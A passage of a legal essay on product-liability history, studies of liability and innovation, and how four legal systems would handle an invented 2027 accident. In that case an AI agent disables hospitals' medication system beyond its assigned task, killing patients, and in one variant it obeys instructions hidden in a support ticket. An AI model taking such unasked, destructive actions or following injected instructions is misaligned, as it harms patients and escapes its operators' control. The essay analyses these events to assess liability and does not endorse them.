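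Judges gave buyers of dangerous goods their protection. Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer. He was travelling at eight miles an hour, according to the dissenting judge, when a wooden wheel collapsed and threw him out. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and hadn't inspected it. Under the old rule, a manufacturer normally owed a duty of care only to its own customer, which here was the dealer.

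In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916), Judge Benjamin Cardozo of the New York Court of Appeals held that a manufacturer owes care to the people who will use its product if the product is reasonably certain to endanger life when badly made. He could do this without openly overruling much, because New York judges had made exceptions since 1852 for a mislabelled poison, a painter's scaffold and an exploding coffee urn. Cardozo argued that these exceptions had become the rule, and wrote that *Losee v Clute* "must be confined to its special facts". He also argued that progress supported the victim's claim, because rules from the days of the stagecoach didn't fit modern travel and the law had to follow "the needs of life in a developing civilization".

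MacPherson still had to show carelessness. The Supreme Court of California dropped that requirement in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc* (1963). In 1957, William Greenman was using a combination power tool his wife had given him as a lathe when a piece of wood flew out and hit him on the forehead. His experts blamed inadequate screws. The manufacturer argued that he had waited too long to complain. Justice Roger Traynor upheld the jury's award of $65,000 and held that a maker is strictly liable when a defect in its product injures someone. The purpose, he wrote, was to put the cost of such injuries on manufacturers instead of on injured people "who are powerless to protect themselves".

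Most American states followed within about 15 years. Schwartz thought the change was smaller than it looked, because judges kept deciding claims about design and warnings much as they decided negligence claims. Rabin reports that Schwartz dated the end of the expansion to the mid-1980s.

| Protection | Leading ruling | What ended or weakened it | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A railway doesn't pay an employee for a colleague's mistake with a switch | *Farwell*, 1842 | Massachusetts statute, 1887 | 45 |
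| Other employers don't pay for a colleague's mistake | *Farwell*, 1842 | Workers' compensation, from 1911 | About 70 |
| A careless owner doesn't pay for houses a fire reaches later | *Ryan*, 1866 | Later rulings, from 1872 | 6, longer for some buildings in New York |
| The owner of a boiler pays only if careless | *Losee v. Buchanan*, 1873 | Courts made carelessness easier to prove | Largely survives |
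| A maker owes no care to most people who didn't buy from it | *Losee v. Clute*, 1873 | *MacPherson*, 1916 | 43 |
| A maker pays only if careless | *MacPherson*, 1916 | *Greenman*, 1963 | 47 |

The dates are rough because each state moved at its own pace. Courts weakened *Ryan* fastest. In 1872 New York's own judges let a landowner recover after fire spread from a railway's track to woodland, and in 1877 the US Supreme Court upheld a verdict for a man whose mill burned after sparks from a steamboat set fire to a grain elevator. The rule in *Losee v. Buchanan* lasted longest, but its requirement that plaintiffs prove carelessness became easier to meet. In *Rose v. Stephens & Condit Transp. Co* (1882), a federal court in New York held that a jury may infer carelessness from a boiler explosion, so the owner has to explain it.

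None of these rulings had an expiry date, and the protections didn't end when the industries matured. They typically lasted 40 to 70 years, and Section 230 has already lasted 30. This is a reason to doubt that relief given "at an early stage", as Xiao Wan put it in Hangzhou, will end when that stage does. However, the list includes only famous rulings, and a protection that judges dropped after three years would not have become famous.

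How these rules ended also matters for AI. Legislators acted for workers, who were numerous and organised and whose deaths made the news. Judges acted for consumers, starting with the products most likely to kill. The exceptions for poison and scaffolds are the best historical evidence that a court would refuse to extend an early ruling about a chatbot's trivial mistake to a fatal one. *Walker* is the best evidence that a court would extend it. Courts seem less likely to make such exceptions when a rule depends on how the victim is classified than when it depends on a judgment that the danger was small.

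### Measured effects on innovation

There is hardly any usable data for the nineteenth century on whether the industries needed liability relief, but economists have studied later changes in liability.

W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), compared large American manufacturers in the early 1980s. They used insurance records to estimate liability costs in each line of business and related these to the share of sales that companies spent on research. At average liability costs, liability raised that share by about 15%, so a company that would have spent 2% of its sales on research spent 2.3%. At very high costs, liability reduced the share. Liability affected research on products more than research on production methods, which makes sense if companies were redesigning products to avoid lawsuits.

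The method compares different businesses at about the same time, so part of the relationship may come from innovation increasing liability. A company that introduces many new products may attract both more research money and more lawsuits. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that any increase in liability reduces innovation.

*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, examines a case in which liability rose sharply. Vitek, a small company, made jaw implants coated with DuPont's Teflon. The implants broke down, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont won, but its defence took about ten years and cost more than $40 million. DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

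Galasso and Luo used a difference-in-differences method to compare patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after the suits. Implant patents fell by about 36% relative to the others. Patents for the materials did not change significantly, because implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers of raw materials from most such suits but left implant makers liable.

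This is the strongest evidence for the companies' side. The harm to innovation came through a supplier that earned almost nothing from the product and could stop selling with little loss. The money went on legal defence rather than compensation, so the shutdown of Ross Intelligence is a closer parallel than any verdict.

In an earlier paper, *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Galasso and Luo found that liability relief can also reduce innovation. Many American states have capped the damages patients can recover from doctors and hospitals. After a state adopted a cap, inventors there filed roughly 15% fewer patents for medical devices. The drop was largest in the fields where patients sue most often, with no clear effect on the most valuable patents. The likely reason is that doctors who worry less about lawsuits have less use for equipment that prevents mistakes.

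Companies often cite Josh Lerner's study of cloud computing, which concerns copyright, to show what a court can do for an industry. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that Cablevision did not infringe copyright by letting customers record television programmes on its servers. Lerner (2011) compared venture capital investment in American and European cloud companies and estimated that the ruling added between $728 million and $1.3 billion in investment over two and a half years. A technology industry association paid for the research. Lerner and Greg Rafert later found that investment fell after French and German courts ruled against similar services.

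The direction of the effect is believable, but its size is less certain, because the ruling came a month before the financial crisis, which hit European and American investors differently, and because American cloud companies had a head start. A copyright ruling also determines whether a business may operate as planned, whereas an injury ruling usually determines who pays when something goes wrong.

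### Studies that counted injuries

Investment and patents are what these researchers could count. A few others have looked at accidents, and their results conflict.

Since 1994, federal law has barred most suits against the makers of small aircraft once a plane is 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012) compared planes on either side of that age and found that accidents became less likely once the maker could no longer be sued. Owners and pilots seem to have taken more care when they expected less compensation. Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd (2007) studied American states that limited liability between 1981 and 2000. They linked the reforms as a group to about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, not counting road accidents, although they linked one type of reform to more deaths. They suggested that lower liability costs make medicines and safety equipment cheaper.

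In medicine, by contrast, Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black (2022) found that hospitals generally became less safe after liability relief. They compared five states that capped malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005 with other states.

Control over the danger may explain part of the difference. A pilot can inspect the plane and stay on the ground in bad weather, while a patient under anaesthetic can do nothing. The man who asked a chatbot about his swollen calf is somewhere in between, since he could have phoned a doctor. The cyclist he might have hit had no more control than the patient, and relieving the developer of liability would not make the cyclist more careful.

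### Applying the results to AI

The curve that Viscusi and Moore found is the most useful result for AI, but nobody knows where AI companies are on it, partly because their settlement amounts are secret. If liability still costs the large developers little compared with their sales, a moderate increase would be more likely to raise their spending on safer products than to drive them out of the market. That could change after one very large verdict.

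The implant study applies to some AI companies better than others. A developer that runs its own chatbot depends on it for revenue and is unlikely to stop selling it because of a lawsuit. The suppliers most like DuPont provide a small part for little or no money, such as a firm that sells training data or a volunteer who publishes a code module. They have the strongest case for relief, and Congress's 1998 law shows that legislators can protect such suppliers without protecting the company that designs the finished product. China's relief for open-source modules is similar in this respect.

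Patents are also a poor measure of innovation in AI, where companies keep many of their best methods secret or publish them without a patent. A fall in AI patents after a harsh ruling might show only that companies had given their lawyers other priorities, and a steady number would prove little. Release dates, prices and the number of new companies would be better evidence.

The main limit of these studies is the size of the harms they cover. The companies were mostly insured or large enough to pay, and their accidents injured people one at a time or in groups that insurers could plan for. None of the studies tests Shavell's prediction that liability has less effect on the precautions of a company that couldn't pay for the accident it might cause.

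## One serious AI accident under four legal systems

No court has yet dealt with an AI accident that injured hundreds of people at once, so this example is invented. In January 2027 a developer starts selling an AI agent as an online service. In June a contractor that maintains software for 200 hospitals asks the agent to clear a backlog of failed updates. The agent identifies the cause as the hospitals' medication system, which checks doses and controls the drug cabinets, and disables it. The hospitals need three weeks to restore it. In that time, wrong or missed doses kill 12 patients and injure 400.

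The losses total $5 billion. Patients and their families lose $500 million, the hospitals lose $3 billion through cancelled operations and emergency staffing, and businesses such as drug suppliers lose the other $1.5 billion. A mostly financial loss is realistic. The insurer Parametrix estimated that a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024 cost large American companies $5.4 billion.

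The developer has $1 billion, including its insurance, and the contractor has $50 million. In the developer's own tests, the agent disabled software it had not been told to touch about once in 10,000 tasks. Asking a person to confirm such steps would have prevented most of these failures, but the developer left out this safeguard because no rival had it.

The table compares China, California, Germany and England, assuming that the patients and both companies are in the same place and the losses are the same everywhere.

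| Question | China | California | Germany | England | Effect of innovation-minded rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is easiest to sue? | Hospital | Hospital or developer | Hospital or developer | Hospital | None |
| Is the agent a product? | Probably not | Undecided | Yes | No | Chinese courts may rule out strict liability; EU legislators chose it |
| When is the developer liable? | If careless | If careless, perhaps without fault | Without fault | If careless | A court could excuse it for following industry custom |
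| Who must produce its records? | Developer, or the court may believe the patient | Developer, before trial | Developer, or the court presumes a defect | Developer, before trial | Little |
| How strong must proof of causation be? | Highly probable | More likely than not | Judge convinced, with help from presumptions | More likely than not | None |
| What does a liable developer owe if the contractor is bankrupt? | Its own share | Its share and part of the contractor's | Everything | Everything | None |
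| Can other businesses recover lost income? | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | None, since the rules predate AI |
| Could the patients collect? | Probably | Probably | Probably | Yes, if the hospital is liable | None; insolvency is the danger |

### Suing the hospital

An English patient's best claim is probably against the NHS trust that runs the hospital, since the individual doctors and nurses may have done nothing wrong. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains that the *Bolam* test still applies when clinicians use AI. Under that test, a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way, so staff who switched promptly to paper charts shouldn't be liable. The patient would rely instead on the trust's duty to protect its patients, which it can't hand over to a contractor. The taskforce applied that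 duty to a faulty diagnostic tool, but a trust might argue that maintaining software is further removed from patient care. If that argument fails, a state-run scheme pays the patient, even if the developer is insolvent.

German patients have a contract with the hospital or its operator, which is liable for the mistakes of anyone it uses to perform that contract. The German Civil Code also presumes a treatment error when a risk the hospital could fully control injures a patient. The hospital would reply that it couldn't control an agent running on a contractor's computers, though it did choose the contractor.

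In China, a patient normally has to prove that the hospital was careless, but the Civil Code lets someone injured by a defective medical device claim from the hospital as well as the maker. The patient would need to show that the medication system was a medical device and that it was defective because it was so easy to switch off. Scholars have mostly worked on a different problem. Zhang Xiaomei (2026), in *The dilemmas and solutions of applying medical malpractice liability to diagnostic-support AI*, wants courts to ask whether doctors carefully rechecked an AI system's output. That would help if staff had followed a wrong recommendation, but here the system stopped making recommendations.

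Californian patients can sue a careless hospital, but a 1975 statute, passed to hold down doctors' insurance costs, limits what they can recover for pain and bereavement. For claims in 2027, the limit against a hospital is $510,000 for an injury and $700,000 for a death. The cap doesn't protect software developers, so patients have a reason to sue the developer too.

### Suing the developer

It matters a great deal that the agent acted and didn't just produce text. The newspaper in *Krone* escaped strict liability because it only gave advice, and American free-speech law protects words most strongly. Both arguments are much weaker for a developer whose agent turned off a hospital system.

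This should also help patients in China, where the Hangzhou court reasoned that information is rarely dangerous. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* lists that ruling among the cases that matter for judicial practice. However, the law professor Sun Haoliang argues in Legal Daily that generative AI stays under fault liability even in high-risk medical uses, which only raise the provider's duty of care. *Updating the Law on AI Product Liability* (2024), a Chinese law article, argues instead that a product doesn't have to be tangible and that even AI-generated information could be one.

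The classification affects punitive damages as well as the burden of proof. The Civil Code allows punitive damages when a maker knowingly sells a defective product that kills or seriously injures someone. If the agent is a service, families cannot use that rule, even though the developer's test results are the kind of evidence it was written for.

Under fault liability, the case depends on whether the developer should have included a confirmation step. A Chinese judge who followed the Hangzhou court's market-average standard might excuse the developer because its rivals had no such step either. But that court also expected more where lives are at stake, and the developer would probably lose on the factors the Supreme People's Court (SPC) lists for judging fault. Its best defense is that it sold a general-purpose agent and didn't know a hospital contractor was using it. This is the one point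 in the main case where a court's concern for the industry could plausibly change whether the developer has to pay the patients.

A Californian court could consider the effect on the industry in a different way, when deciding whether the developer owed a duty of care. Everyone in the state owes a general duty of care, but judges can create an exception after weighing several factors, including the burden on the defendant and the consequences for the community. A developer could argue that liability for agents would deprive the public of useful technology. The foreseeability of the harm and the availability of insurance are also factors, and both weigh heavily against an exception here. If a judge did treat the agent as a product, the patients wouldn't need to have bought it to claim under strict liability, which California has extended to bystanders since 1969.

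German patients don't have to prove negligence under the new Product Liability Directive. The developer couldn't use the development-risk defence, because it had seen the failure in its own tests. In England the patients do have to prove negligence, and the taskforce's statement expresses doubt that makers of general-purpose systems owe a duty for unforeseeable uses. The test results would help these patients too, because they made it foreseeable that the agent would disable software, even if its use in hospitals was hard to foresee.

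### The records and the missing patients

The evidence is split between the contractor, which has the instructions its engineer typed, and the developer, which has the agent's logs and the test results. If the contractor goes bankrupt, its records may be lost, so the patients' lawyers should immediately ask for an order to preserve them.

Californian lawyers can demand documents and question employees under oath before trial. English lawyers get the relevant documents but seldom question witnesses before the hearing. In Germany the directive's disclosure rules apply. In China, if the developer withholds its logs, the court may believe the patients. Chinese courts can also collect and preserve evidence themselves when a party can't get it, according to Legal Daily. The SPC requires judges to make full use of technical specialists, and People's Court Daily reports that the SPC's adjudication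 committee strengthened this duty during drafting. In a commentary on the Opinions, the journalist Cheng Zijiao argues that procedural rules like these can matter more than substantive ones, since victims usually start without evidence.

Since January 2026, a California statute has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

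Proving that the outage caused each injury would be harder, because wrong doses hurt patients in normal weeks too. Suppose these hospitals usually see 300 comparable injuries in three weeks and saw 700 during the outage. If nobody can tell which injuries would have happened anyway, each patient has a 400 in 700 chance, about 57%, of having been hurt by the outage. That is more likely than not, so all 700 could in principle recover in California and England, although English judges distrust claims that rest on statistics alone. In China, where the claimant has to show a high probability, all 700 could lose. German judges must also be firmly convinced, but the directive's presumption for technically complex cases could lower that standard to a likely link.

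None of these standards exists to help technology companies. Yet depending on which one applies, the number of people who recover damages ranges from zero to more than the number the outage injured.

### The contractor's share

A judge finds the developer 40% responsible and the contractor 60%, because the contractor gave the agent permission to change hospital systems. The contractor has spent its $50 million on lawyers. Who bears its $300 million share of the patients' losses?

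In Germany and England the patients can collect the full $500 million from the developer, which then has a worthless claim against the contractor. In California each defendant is responsible for all the medical bills and lost earnings, but only for its own share of the damages for pain and bereavement. If the bills and lost earnings are $200 million and the damages for pain and bereavement are $300 million, the developer owes $200 million plus its 40% share of the $300 million, or $320 million in total.

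China's Civil Code might leave the patients worst off. Article 1172 is the basis for the SPC's rule that each party in a driver-assistance crash pays for its own share, according to Internet Info Agency's *Supreme Court Issues First Judicial Rules on AI* (2026). Here, that article would limit the developer's liability to $200 million unless the patients showed that each company's mistake alone was enough to cause the harm. Each company would then be liable for the full amount.

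A&O Shearman uses the term "squeezed middle" for companies in the contractor's position, which owe the victims compensation but often can't pass the cost on to the developer.

### Money lost without injury

The hospitals and their suppliers lost $4.5 billion between them, most of it pure economic loss. The standard English case on such loss is *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973). Workmen cut a power cable and stopped a factory's furnace. The Court of Appeal allowed the owner £368 for the metal that spoiled and £400 for the profit on it. It refused £1,767 for the four further batches the factory could have made while the power was off. Lord Denning thought that people generally put up with power cuts, and that claims would have no end if the courts allowed them for this kind of loss.

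German courts reached nearly the same position through different reasoning. The Civil Code protects listed interests such as health and property, but the list doesn't include lost income. In 1958, Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused compensation to a business that stopped work after a cable was cut, though it later allowed a poultry farmer to recover for eggs that spoiled in an incubator. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2019 against local businesses that had lost customers when a huge gas leak near Los Angeles drove residents away. The Hangzhou court took a similar view in Liang's case over the wrong campus.

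So the suppliers would probably recover nothing from the developer under any of the four legal systems. The hospitals could claim for spoiled medicines and perhaps for corrupted systems, but to recover lost income they would have to sue the contractor under its contract.

The bar on claims for pure economic loss helps AI companies more than any explicit mention of innovation in a judgment so far. It also helps the injured patients. The developer has $1 billion, so it can pay the patients' $500 million in full if theirs are the only claims courts recognise. If courts recognised the whole $5 billion and ranked every claimant equally, each would get 20% of their claim, and the patients would collect $100 million. France has no general bar of this kind, so patients there might have to share the developer's money with more businesses.

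### What a death is worth

The four systems would also award very different compensation for the same 12 deaths. Chinese courts usually set death compensation at 20 times the average annual disposable income of city residents. That income was 54,188 yuan in 2024, so the usual award would be about 1.08 million yuan ($150,000) a person. The multiple is lower for victims over 60. England has a fixed bereavement payment, which the government set at £15,120 in 2020, and dependants can also claim for the support they have lost. When German legislators introduced bereavement payments in 2017, they expected them to be around €10,000.

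A Californian jury has no formula for setting damages, and no cap limits what it can award against the developer. It could add punitive damages because of what the tests showed, though the US Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards above nine times compensation will survive review. A large punitive award might not help the other victims, because it would come out of the same $1 billion.

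These differences may matter more to a developer deciding whether to add the confirmation step than the choice between fault and strict liability. At 1.08 million yuan each, compensation for 12 deaths would total under $2 million. That amount would do little to deter the developer under strict liability, and under a fault rule it would leave the patients' lawyers little money for experts.

### Suing together

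In California, the 412 patients and families have claims large enough to bring individually, and courts can coordinate them before a single judge. Their injuries differ too much for a class action, in which one claimant represents everyone. A class action would suit the businesses better, if they had a valid claim.

Since October 2023, German consumer associations have been able to sue for damages on behalf of people who sign up. The claims must be essentially similar, so an association would do better to seek a ruling that the agent was defective and let patients claim individually afterwards. English courts can manage similar claims as a group, but each claimant has to join. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court blocked a claim on behalf of millions of iPhone users who hadn't joined, because each person's loss needed separate proof.

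Chinese law lets large groups of claimants sue through representatives they choose, and prosecutors can bring public interest cases, but officials have sometimes dealt with mass injury outside the courts. In 2008, milk powder containing the chemical melamine made almost 300,000 children ill and killed six. Dairy companies paid 1.1 billion yuan into a scheme that offered families 200,000 yuan for a death, 30,000 for a serious illness and 2,000 for a mild one. Courts were slow to accept lawsuits. Sanlu, the company at the centre of the scandal, went bankrupt, and its ordinary creditors received nothing. The scheme probably got money to most families faster than trials would have, but families had no say in the amounts.

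### Paying as the nuclear industry does

Shavell's judgment-proof problem remains. The developer is about $4 billion short of the accident's full cost, so it had too little reason to add the confirmation step. Governments faced the same problem with nuclear power.

The US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private companies wouldn't build reactors while one accident could ruin them. Each large reactor site now carries $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, in annual instalments. Together, the insurance and contributions provide roughly $16 billion, and the industry's liability is capped there unless Congress acts. In 1978 the Supreme Court upheld an earlier and much lower cap, accepting that Congress could limit liability to encourage private nuclear power.

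This is innovation policy in its most open form, and it has lasted for almost 70 years. It differs from a lenient ruling on a chatbot in that victims get a funded source of payment in return for the cap. Other countries struck the bargain differently:

- In Britain the operator of a nuclear site is liable whoever made the mistake, up to a limit that rises to €1.2 billion, and it has to hold insurance or other security.
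- Germany set no limit on operators' liability and required up to €2.5 billion in security. It closed its last reactors in 2023.
- In 2007 China's government limited a nuclear plant operator's liability to 300 million yuan, with up to 800 million more from the state.

If 20 AI developers each promised to pay $250 million after an accident, they could cover the whole $5 billion, and they would have a reason to object when a rival released an agent that switched off other people's software. Nuclear regulators know where every reactor is, but an AI pool would need a rule for deciding who belongs in it, and some developers don't have $250 million. No judge could create such a pool, because it needs a statute, a regulator and an insurer.

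### If the developer had given the model away

If the developer had instead published an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and the contractor had built the agent itself and run it on its own computers, the developer couldn't have seen the failures or sent out a fix.

If the developer gave the model away non-commercially, the EU directive's open-source exclusion protects the developer. A contractor that builds such software into its own product is liable for the defects as the manufacturer. German patients would therefore have a strict liability claim, but against a company with only $50 million. Unless the hospital also paid, they would get at most 10 cents on the dollar. Legislators created the exclusion, and the patients bear the loss because the contractor is insolvent.

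Chinese courts reach a similar result through guidance. The Supreme People's Court tells judges to divide responsibility according to how far the risks of open and closed models can spread and how well anyone can control them. The first factor weighs against open models, while the second favours their developers, and the court doesn't say which should prevail. Cheng Zijiao argues that strict rules would crush open-source communities and small developers before they hurt the big companies. *Updating the Law on AI Product Liability* treats a separate open-source defence as unnecessary.

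California and England have no special rule, so the patients would have to argue that publishing the model was itself careless. They would need evidence that the developer knew how the model behaved when connected to other people's systems. A developer that ran no tests would be harder to hold liable, which discourages testing.

### If a criminal had caused it

In a variation on the case, an extortionist hides instructions in a support ticket. The original agent reads the ticket, follows the instructions and disables the medication system. The extortionist is liable under all four legal systems but will probably never pay damages.

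German patients keep their claim, because the directive doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability when someone else's act contributes to the damage. They have to show that the agent was less secure than the public is entitled to expect. That looks achievable, because AI agents are well known to be susceptible to hidden instructions.

In California the claim depends on how the judge describes the developer's conduct. Companies usually have no duty to protect people from a stranger's crime unless they have a special relationship with one of them. Their position is worse if they created the risk themselves, as a developer arguably does by selling an agent that obeys strangers. The English taskforce expects liability for misuse to be rare, and A&O Shearman adds that a developer with extensive safeguards may meet the standard of care even if it owes a duty. The taskforce's comparison with a knife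 maker and the usual reluctance to blame one person for another's crime fit a customer who sets out to do harm better than they fit a hijacked agent that the contractor was using properly.

The SPC's rules on malicious prompts deal with harmful content, so a Chinese judge would have to extend them, extend the red-flag rule for obvious wrongs, or apply ordinary fault rules. The result does not seem to depend on a wish to protect the industry in any of the four legal systems.

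### If nobody had been hurt

Finally, suppose instead that the hospitals switch to paper in time. Nobody dies, and the $5 billion loss is entirely financial, with $3.5 billion falling on the hospitals and $1.5 billion on other businesses.

Germany's strict liability no longer applies, because the directive doesn't cover lost profits. The other businesses have almost no claim under any of the four systems. The hospitals can sue the contractor, but its $50 million would cover less than 2% of their claims. The contractor's contract with the developer probably caps what the contractor can recover at one year's fees.

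Delta Air Lines is testing a limit like that. It blames CrowdStrike's 2024 update for losses of about $500 million, and CrowdStrike's lawyers have argued that the contract caps its liability in the single-digit millions. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta pursue a claim for gross negligence, which such caps often don't cover. Delta had a contract with the company that caused the outage, but the hospitals here have no such contract, and the contractor may not have the money for years of litigation.

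Legal systems treat liability caps differently. German courts often strike down standard terms that limit liability for a contract's essential duties, even between businesses. English courts ask whether a standard term is reasonable. Chinese law voids a clause that excuses property loss caused deliberately or through gross negligence. If the contractor defeated the cap on one of these grounds, the developer's $1 billion would become available, and the hospitals' recovery could rise from under 2 cents to about 30 cents on the dollar.
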